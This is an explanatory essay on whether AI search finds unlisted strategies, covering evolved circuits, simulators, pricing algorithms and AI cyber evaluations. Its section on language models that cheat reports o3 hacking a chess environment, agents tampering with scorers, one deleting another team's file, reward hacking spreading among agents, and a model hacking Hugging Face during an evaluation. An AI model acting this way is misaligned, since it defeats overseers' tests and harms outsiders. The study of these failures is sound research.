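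This was harder than it sounds, and many people thought it couldn't be done. The circuit had no clock or outside components, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasted roughly 100,000 times as long.

Each generation had 50 designs, each specified by 1,800 bits. Thompson's system loaded every design onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between the circuit's average output for the two frequencies. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. From around generation 4,100, the best circuit worked without visible errors.

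Thompson then froze cells to find out which ones the circuit needed. It needed only 32 of the 100, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Freezing these unconnected cells still made the circuit worse, so they must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The possible actions in this task could be listed completely, as the settings of 1,800 two-way switches. The chip's designers meant its cells to behave as logic gates, and an engineer would have planned the circuit on that basis. But Thompson's algorithm scored the chip's physical behavior, so any effect that improved the score could become part of the design. Listing every possible action therefore doesn't make a domain closed if the actions have effects that nobody has listed.

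The circuit depended on these effects, but it worked over the whole 10°C range of temperatures in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the
previously best circuit scored about 7% lower, but another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that produced a radio. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, built from ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with frequencies within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but didn't oscillate stably. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals only had to stay steady for the two-millisecond measurement.

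Other circuits relied on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, and some stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

The algorithms that designed these circuits contained no knowledge of electronics and could do nothing else. They clearly show that an agent less capable than people can surprise them. They had an advantage over human engineers because they could test a design without a theory of how it worked.

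### Loopholes in software

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. The organisers selected these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the collection can't show how common such surprises are. In many, the algorithm exploited an error in a simulator, but others involved real software or real robots.

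One example comes from a 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, where programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One evolved player won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their internal copy of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The move was legal, but it worked because the computers running the game had limited memory, which the rules didn't describe.

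GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, found similar loopholes. Researchers asked it to fix a sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks.

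Whether these tricks count as surprising strategies depends on what "works" means. They raised the score, but the researchers still had a broken sorting program. Such tricks don't help someone who hopes AI will find better medicines. They matter more to someone who worries that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend, because the tricks do achieve the system's goal.

A few of the surprises were also useful to the researchers. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to reach a light. In the textbook solution, the robot steers gently towards the brighter side. Many evolved robots instead spun in eccentric circles that drifted towards the light, which looked inefficient but kept working at high speeds and got stuck in corners less often. The researchers found that a very large share of the possible controllers produced spinning,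 while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance of settings, so spinning was easier for a random search to find.

### Language models that cheat

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI systems, tested whether language models would cheat to win. Its researchers told each model to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports the study's revised results. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software environment in 88% of its runs and never won by playing chess. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

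One of o3's methods was to edit the file that stored the board. Arbital's list includes the physical version of this, switching the pieces while the opponent looks away. The option was outside the rules of chess, but people understood it and could easily have predicted it. The study is good evidence that an instruction to win doesn't confine a system to the game, but it doesn't support strong uncontainability.

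The high rate for o3 also reflects the task, since cheating was the only realistic way to do what the instruction asked. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scorer or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

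The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, except the last, which Faisal reports from the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The cybersecurity tests it covers ask a model to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules, and every model analysed tried to cheat in some runs. If agents cheated mainly because they were smart enough to see options that people had missed, the strongest models should have cheated most. AISI thinks the details of a model's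 training matter a great deal.

AISI measured these rates by using another language model to flag cheating, after checking that model against examples that people had identified, and it treats the results as lower bounds. By definition, people wouldn't recognise a strongly uncontainable strategy, so a monitor built around known cheats could easily miss one. We can therefore learn little about such strategies from low rates.

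Agents have also gone beyond the boundaries of a test and affected outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, counts this among several serious containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that summer.

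### The cost of a larger search

A larger space of actions usually contains more winning strategies, but it may also be much harder to search. Suppose a closed task has a million possible plans, of which 100 succeed. A random plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If allowing outside actions raises the number of plans to a trillion, of which a million succeed, there are 10,000 times as many winning plans, but a random plan's chance of success falls to 1 in a million.

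At a thousand tries a second, the average search would grow from ten seconds to about 17 minutes, which hardly matters. If each try in the open task takes a week, the longer search would take about 19,000 years.

An unlisted strategy can be more common than the intended one, as it was for the robots that spun towards the light. Opening up the task then makes the search easier. But nobody knows how often this happens, and a collection of successful surprises favours strategies that were easy to find.

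Scoring can matter more than the size of the space. Thompson's 1,800 bits allow about 10^542 configurations, and his algorithm tested only about 250,000 designs. It succeeded because the score rewarded small improvements. In a simplified version of the problem, exactly one setting of the bits works, and the score is the number of correct bits. A program could find the answer by changing one bit at a time and keeping each change that raised the score, which takes at most 1,800 changes. With a pass-or-fail score, the program would have to get all 1,800 bits right at once.

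In real circuits, the effect of one bit depends on others, but Thompson saw the same problem in practice. His earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Even the improved score had to be calibrated carefully, because otherwise the search got stuck on useless circuits that copied the input to the output.

Layzell had similar trouble with his oscillators. When he rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, the search couldn't get started, because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He had to reward any strong output, even noise. This made the search possible, but it also created a loophole that helped the evolved radios get high scores.

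The hardware and digital evolution cases therefore show that unlisted options exist, and that a simple algorithm can find some of them when it gets a fast automatic score. They are much weaker evidence about an agent without such a score. In the negotiation example, the probability that machines can find better strategies was 68% after the results in mathematics. Cases like these would raise it only to about 70%, assuming they had a 95% chance of turning up if machines can find better strategies and an 85% chance if they can't.

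Language models are a partial answer to this objection. The chess study produced a hack without breeding thousands of generations of o3, because the model already knew a lot about computers and could guess what to try. But this knowledge comes largely from human writing, so the model should favour tricks that someone already knows. The model could also see at once what its commands did to the game.

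Large groups of agents could make searching even easier, because only one of them has to make a discovery. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating on automated tests spreads. The agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, when they had no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

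Sharing works well here because a trick that fools an automated test once will usually fool it again. A thousand agents planning the same peace negotiation could share ideas just as quickly, but they would have only one negotiation in which to test them.

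## Discovery when the simulator is wrong or missing

Agents planning a peace negotiation could test thousands of ideas if they had a program that accurately predicted how the delegates would react. Nobody has such a program. Engineers have long faced a milder version of this problem, because their simulators of robots and reactors are useful but partly wrong. A strategy developed in a simulator often performs worse in the real world, a loss engineers call the *sim-to-real gap*.

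### What a simulator provides

Drone racing shows how much a search gains from a simulator. Human pilots wear headsets that show video from the drone's camera and steer it through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km an hour or more. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe training an autonomous drone called Swift to race against human pilots.

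Swift's control network practised for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation, with a hundred simulated drones flying at once. Each crash took five points off the score but damaged no hardware. After each run, the simulator put the drone at a randomly chosen gate, in nearly the same state as on an earlier pass, so it could practise a hard turn repeatedly without flying the rest of the lap. Part of the training program also had access to the drone's exact position and speed, which a real drone has to estimate.

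Negotiators have none of these advantages. If a proposal makes a delegate walk out, the negotiators cannot rerun the meeting with gentler wording, because everyone remembers the first attempt.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* bounds how far a simulator's prediction can be from the real result. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits it to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who published it in 2002.

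Suppose a plan has H steps and each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so the most it can earn is H. At every step, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most ε. The simulated and real runs then have at most an ε chance of separating at each step, and by step t the chance that they have separated is at most about εt. Once they have, the simulator can be wrong by up to one point per step. Adding this up over the whole plan gives

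ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) ≈ εH²/2

Doubling the number of steps therefore quadruples the possible error. The table uses an ε of 0.001, which would be very good for a simulator of people.

| Steps (H) | Simple bound, εH²/2 | Tighter bound | Tighter bound as a share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 368 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

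The simple bound is useless in the last row because it allows an error of 50,000 points for a plan that can earn at most 10,000. The tighter bound takes into account that two runs can separate only once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) criticizes the original lemma for the same reason, since its bound becomes vacuous at the long horizons researchers often use.

Errors in scoring add up more slowly. If the simulator predicts events perfectly but its score for each step is off by 0.001, the total error after 1,000 steps is at most one point.

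ε is hard to determine for a real simulator. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the lemma uses the largest error over all possible situations and actions, while engineers can measure errors only in the situations they have data on. They also usually measure a different kind of error. A simulator that always puts a robot's hand one millimetre from its true position is accurate by most standards, but it gives the true position a probability of zero, so its ε is 1. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that this mismatch, rather than errors building up over time, may explain why learned simulators have a bad reputation.

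Whether the millimetre matters depends on how fast small differences grow or shrink. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound for systems that respond smoothly, and it depends on the most that a small difference can grow in one step. If the effective horizon is about 100 steps and differences shrink to 0.9 of their size at each step, the bound is about a tenth of what it would be if they stayed the same size. At the same horizon, the bound no longer holds if differences can grow by more than about 1% a step. The effect of a careless remark in a negotiation can grow much faster than that.

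All of these are worst cases. Errors may cancel out, and a strategy that keeps checking what is really happening can correct many of them.

### Why search favours the simulator's mistakes

The simulation lemma applies to one given strategy. A search compares a huge number of strategies and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which creates another problem even if the simulator is right about nearly every strategy compared.

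Suppose a program tries a million candidate strategies. Ten are excellent, and another 100 score just as well only because they exploit a flaw in the simulator. The simulator is wrong about just one candidate in 10,000, but only 10 of the 110 top scorers, or about 9%, are excellent.

Searching more doesn't raise the share of high-scoring candidates that really work. Ten million candidates with the same proportions would give 100 excellent strategies and 1,000 that exploit flaws in the simulator, so only 9% of the high scorers would still be real. The share could even fall if the program moves on to stranger candidates, where engineers have had less chance to check the simulator. A flaw may also produce scores that no real strategy can reach, and then every candidate at the top of the list is false.

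If engineers remove 90 of the simulator's 100 flaws, half of the remaining top scorers are real. They can also test the top scorers in the real world. Picking at random from the original 110, they would need about ten tests on average to find one that works. That is manageable when a test takes a minute and the worst result is a broken propeller.

### Drones that raced real pilots

Swift's makers first trained it in an ordinary simulator, then flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds while cameras around the track recorded its exact position. From this they learned where the simulator had been wrong about the drone's motion and sensors. They corrected the simulator for these errors and trained Swift for another 20 million steps.

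They then raced it against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup winner | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost ten races, two because it was slower and eight because it hit a gate or its opponent.

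Some of Swift's speed came from unusual flying. Pilots turn early to face the next gate, while Swift turned later and relied on other cues to locate itself. In the hardest manoeuvre, a descending half-loop through two gates, Swift was slower than the pilots at the beginning and the end but faster overall because it took a tighter line. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that pilots plan only about one gate ahead. Swift's flying is a modest example of a surprising strategy that carried over from a simulator to the world. Swift also had advantages unrelated to strategy, such as a reaction time of 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for expert pilots.

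The 50 seconds of real flight seem to have been essential. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's method with three others, all of which could complete the track in an idealised simulator. The fastest followed a path computed in advance. When they made either the simulated air or the simulated sensors more realistic, none of the three completed a lap, while Swift's method became only slightly slower. The comparison was not quite fair, because only Swift's method had used the real data. Giving the others the same data about sensor errors helped, but they still couldn't complete the track reliably.

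Swift had learned the quirks of one track, and a change in lighting could make it fail. MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology, faced a harder test at a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers supplied both the drones and the track, so it had to cope with unfamiliar equipment. It used a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors, without GPS. It reached 100 km an hour and beat every other autonomous team, according to 张 (2026), *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, reports that it also beat three human former world champions.

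### Plasma in a reactor

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The plasma moves and changes shape quickly, so a control system has to adjust the magnets constantly. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator to control all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, then ran it on the real machine without further training.

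It worked, with typical errors in the basic test of 620 amperes in plasma current and three quarters of a centimetre in shape. The researchers considered it reasonable to aim for errors of no more than 5,000 amperes and 2 centimetres.

The team handled simulator errors differently from Swift's makers. They varied uncertain properties, such as the plasma's resistance, during training so that the network couldn't rely on exact values. They also stopped any simulated run that entered conditions where they knew the simulator was poor. This prevented the search from exploiting those flaws, but the method works only for known flaws.

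The controller adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second, so it made about 9,000 decisions in a 0.9-second test. The simulation lemma allows enormous errors over so many steps. Errors that large didn't occur, probably because the controller measured the real plasma at each step and could correct a deviation while it was still small. The number of steps matters less when feedback is fast. Negotiators also adjust as they go, but they may not learn for months that they have offended someone.

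In the most unusual experiment, the network held two separate "droplets" of plasma in the machine for 200 milliseconds. The researchers set the goal of keeping both droplets steady while raising their currents, and the network determined their shapes. Existing methods could probably have done this with much more work. The result is better evidence that a controller trained in simulation can work on a real machine than that it can find something experts would have missed.

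### Designs for detectors and radio surfaces

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues used search to design detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. These detectors split laser light, send it along different paths and compare the beams. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) presents 50 layouts that performed better than existing designs in simulation. Some use ideas that no human researcher had explored. The team could simplify many of them enough to explain how they work.

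The evidence for these designs comes from simulation. Physicists understand lasers and mirrors very well, so the predictions are much more trustworthy than those for a simulated treaty would be. But the search might still favour layouts that work only because the simulator leaves something out, such as small imperfections in the mirrors. Testing a full design would mean building an enormous and expensive instrument, so physicists can't build each one to see whether it works. The paper's conditions for using the method elsewhere are almost the same as those in Hassabis's Nobel lecture, except that they require a simulator even when data is plentiful.

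Radio engineers can test their designs more cheaply. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes a search for thin patterned surfaces that filter, control or absorb radio waves. A neural network predicts each pattern's behavior much faster than a full calculation would, and the search looks for patterns with the required response. If the network's predictions are wrong, the search could choose patterns that only appear to work. The researchers therefore built three surfaces and confirmed the performance of the absorbing one by experiment.

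In the negotiation example, these engineering successes only slightly raise the probability that a machine's strategies would work when carried out, from about 51% to about 54%. This assumes the successes had a 95% chance of happening if the strategies would work and an 85% chance if they would not. The simulators were good because they were based on known laws of physics, and there are no such laws for what a delegate will accept.

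### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Pricing is closer to negotiation, because the result depends on how somebody else responds. Economists have studied whether pricing programs could learn to avoid competing with each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two firms. In each period, both firms chose one of 15 prices at the same time, and a formula calculated their sales and profits.

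Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each action in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry. They had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

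Across 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this response as punishment, with each program having learned that undercutting the other would start a price war and reduce its own profits.

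With typical settings, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle down, or 97 years for a firm that changed its price every hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a more modern algorithm that needs only about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years at that rate. In 36% of the simulations, it learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

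Even in simulation, it is unclear whether the original programs had learned a strategy of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then stopped their learning. These pairs produced the same high prices and the same reaction to a price cut as the original programs. But when one program was forced to raise its price, which gave its rival no reason to punish it, the rival usually cut its own price in the same way. In about nine of ten pairs, prices would have returned to the same pattern after any disturbance. The best departure from the high price increased profits by 17.5% on average, and the programs kept prices high because they had never learned to make it.

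Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then paired each program with a partner from a different training run. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The programs had learned habits that worked with one particular partner. A strategy developed against simulated negotiators could fail against real ones for the same reason, even if all the simulator's rules are correct.

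### German petrol stations

The best-known field study covers petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public authority, so researchers can follow prices almost minute by minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the software increased margins, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

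The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations did, mostly in the middle of 2017. Since a well-run station might both buy software and earn more for other reasons, the researchers also looked at how many of the brand's other stations had adopted it. A brand's decision to support the software should affect whether a station adopts it, but has little to do with that station's manager.

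Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the results. Adoption raised margins by about 15%. In small markets where every station adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than in those where none did. Stations in these markets also became more likely to follow a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

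The data fit the idea that the programs had learned to collude. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in an earlier draft of the study, found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software, which might be the time the programs needed to learn. But a year has only 8,760 hours, about 1% of the periods that the programs in the 2020 simulation typically needed, so programs that changed prices hourly couldn't have learned the same behaviour in the same way. Sellers of the software say it also trains on past data, which could speed up learning.

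Other explanations also fit the data. The software might contain a simple rule to match any price cut, and a competitor's manager might learn that undercutting is pointless. Two stations might use the same company's software, which could coordinate their prices. The data don't show which program a station used, so we can't tell from them which explanation is correct. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

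Prices can even rise because the firms' models are wrong. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions in which this happens. Suppose a gas station would lose 10% of its customers if it alone raised its price, but only 2% if its competitor raised prices too. If the two have usually changed prices together, a program that ignores the competitor will estimate that raising the price loses only 2% of customers, so it will charge more. A similar program at the competing station will do the same. Both stations' profits rise, although neither program has discovered a cooperative strategy.

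Field evidence from other markets also suggests several mechanisms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research in which faster pricing technology raised prices for all sellers even when only some of them had it. Still, the high prices in the 2020 simulation resemble what had already happened in Germany, where margins had risen by the end of 2018 in small markets whose petrol stations had all adopted the software. Simulations may therefore be useful as warnings, although this one came after the event. The resemblance is weaker evidence that a particular strategy carried over, because nobody knows what the stations' programs were doing.

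### Simulators learned from data

When nobody can write down the rules, a program may be able to learn a simulator from recordings. A *world model* is a neural network that predicts, often as video, what will happen after a given action. Robot researchers now use world models to test *policies*, the programs that control a robot, without running the robot.

Several groups have checked these tests against real robots. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated and real runs from the same starting positions on four tasks. The scores rose and fell together, though the simulated ones were slightly too high. Results from *WorldComposer* (2026), which generates virtual copies and variations of real scenes, had a correlation of 0.91, out of a maximum of 1, with real success rates across three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) ranked eight policies in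 nearly the same order as a real-world leaderboard, using only 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

The remaining errors are the kinds that cause trouble for a search. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an earlier world model often showed a robot succeeding when its grip had really failed. According to the line fitted to that model's results, it would give a policy that always fails a success rate of almost 9%. A search could learn to produce these imaginary successes. *DreamTrue*'s improved model almost removed this bias and reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

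A world model can also underestimate the best strategies. *PrimeSim* (2026) took eight policies with success rates from 29% to 85% in a conventional simulator and tested them in its own world model and in an adapted version of a public one. The three best policies had rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the simulator, but about 67%, 69% and 67% in the public model, which therefore ranked the best policy last of the three by a small margin. *PrimeSim*'s own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of only 2.8 percentage points. *DreamTrue* also used a conventional simulator as its reference, so neither result includes the gap between that simulator and a real robot.

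A more basic limit of all five tests is that they used existing policies, which had not gone through a long search for weaknesses in the world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that enters new situations or exploits an error in the model. A better test would run a large search inside the world model and measure how many of the highest-scoring policies work on a real robot.

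### Simulated people

A simulator for negotiation would have to simulate people. Researchers have started to build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would, based on what that person has said before. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) used them to rerun 19 experiments and produced 5,700 sets of answers. For a two-question survey, each simulated person cost around one cent or less, so a million would cost about $6,000 to $11,000.

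The *ExploraTwin* study mainly measured whether the surveys ran properly and produced valid answers. These checks are necessary, but a twin can give a valid answer that the person it models never would. Adding personal detail may not solve this problem, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) concludes that richer descriptions of people do not make the models accurate about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) distinguishes whether twins behave like people from whether their answers can statistically replace real ones.

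Accurate averages could be enough to choose the wording of a survey, but a negotiator has to predict a few particular people, often in a situation they have never faced. If a simulator is right about each delegate's reaction 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about all five members of a delegation 33% of the time. Errors also accumulate over many rounds of talks. With a 5% chance of a serious error in each round, there is a 64% chance that the simulated talks will have diverged from the real ones after 20 rounds.

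Planners could test the top-scoring strategies by having experienced diplomats act out the talks. If 10 of 110 were real, as in the example above, planners would need about ten rehearsals on average to find a real one, or ten weeks at one a week. But a rehearsal is also a simulator, and diplomats with nothing to lose may accept an offer that they would reject if their own country had to live with it.

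## Cyber, where software can be tested by running it

Cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer systems and the defence against them, are the open-world domain most like a game, because a security researcher can test an attack on an exact copy of the program. Diplomats, by comparison, can only act out a negotiation. The similarity is strongest on the researcher's own computer and much weaker on a network that someone else runs and monitors.

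### What software shares with a game

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner doesn't want. An *exploit* is a method of taking advantage of one. An attacker needs both, and AI systems have improved at different rates at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

Software isn't a closed game, because nobody can list everything that might happen to a large program. Programs often behave in ways their authors never intended, much like Thompson's evolved circuit. But a researcher can test this behaviour instead of predicting it. She can install the program on her own computer, give it a strange input, see what happens and restore the computer to its earlier state. If her copy has the same version and settings as the target, it is a simulator with practically no errors for a search to exploit. A thousand copies, each running one test a second, would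 run about 86 million tests a day.

Scoring can also take little effort. If a program crashes, no one has to judge whether something went wrong. To test an attack on a cipher, a researcher picks a secret key at random and checks whether the attack recovers it.

Suppose an AI system reports 1,000 possible flaws, of which 50 are real, and a programmer needs an hour to check each report. Finding the real ones takes 1,000 hours. If the system first tries each report on a copy of the program and passes on only those that cause a crash, the programmer might need just 50 hours. But this check misses flaws that don't cause a crash. If a banking program shows one customer another customer's statement, the tester can recognize the flaw only by knowing who should see what.

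Live networks take away many of these advantages:

| | A copy on the researcher's computer | Somebody else's live network |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Known exactly | Partly unknown, and different from one network to the next |
| Failed attempts | Harmless, and the researcher can start again | May crash the target or alert its owner |
| Defenders | None | May watch for intruders, block them and fix the flaw |
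| Result | Usually clear within seconds | Sometimes unclear for days, even to experts |

### Finding flaws

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the competition, describes the task as building fully autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in real software written in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the code, so they knew what there was to find.

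In the final round, teams found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinals a year earlier, according to DARPA. The average cost per task was about $152. The teams found 54 flaws in 63 challenges, which gives the 86%, and repaired 43 of those flaws, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that took part in the project. In a later discussion, DARPA staff put the number of planted flaws at 70, which would lower the share found to 77%. They also said that the code was 54 million lines long and that finding and repairing a flaw took 45 minutes on average.

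People had designed the planted flaws, so finding them couldn't reveal a kind of flaw that no expert had thought of. The 18 real flaws that the systems also found are better evidence that experts had missed something, though the software's maintainers independently found one of them. Nobody knows how many real flaws were left in the code, so the systems' success rate on real flaws can't be calculated.

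Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own software, and the number of recorded flaws rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the count of serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

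A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws, but the model wasn't necessarily 3.6 times as good at finding them. Organisations were also searching much harder, because Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, an older model with 3.6 times the budget would have produced the same increase. Epoch AI therefore considers the practical gain in finding flaws unclear.

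The best test of Mythos Preview itself may be curl, a data-transfer tool and one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Software that people and machines have searched thoroughly may have few flaws left that models of this generation can find.

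Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, but the model did not find entirely new classes of vulnerability. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noticed that it could combine several low-severity flaws into one serious attack, which is closer to a surprising strategy. Experts label a flaw low-severity when they judge that it can't do much harm, and these combinations showed that some of those judgements were wrong.

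### Exploits and simulated networks

The evidence of progress in building exploits is much clearer. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Most of these tests are much easier than a real attack. One collection of 898 real vulnerabilities describes each flaw to the model and switches off the standard protections. Another, with 41 flaws in a browser component, leaves the protections on but still describes each flaw. A high score shows that a model can build an exploit from a description of the flaw. This ability can also help defenders, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real.

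The UK's AISI has also tested models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent must link many steps into a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on these ranges. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. A commenter in dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* puts the cost of a full takeover at around $10,000. On a harder range, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while no other model had succeeded.

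The same commenter quotes AISI's list of limitations. The ranges had no active defenders, their security software did not block anything, and a model lost no points for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

Alarms could make a large difference in an attack with 32 steps. If each step has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then shuts the attacker out, 19% of attacks that would otherwise succeed will finish. At 10% per step, about 3% will.

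Losing the chance to try again also matters. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt, as on Cooling Tower, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if it can restart the range each time. If the owner of a live network notices the first failure and closes the way in, the agent's chance stays at 30%.

### Attacks on codes

Cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private or prove who sent it, are even more like a game than other software is, because an attack on the mathematics doesn't depend on how someone set up a server.

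HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team, including researchers from Leiden and a Dutch mathematics institute, developed it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

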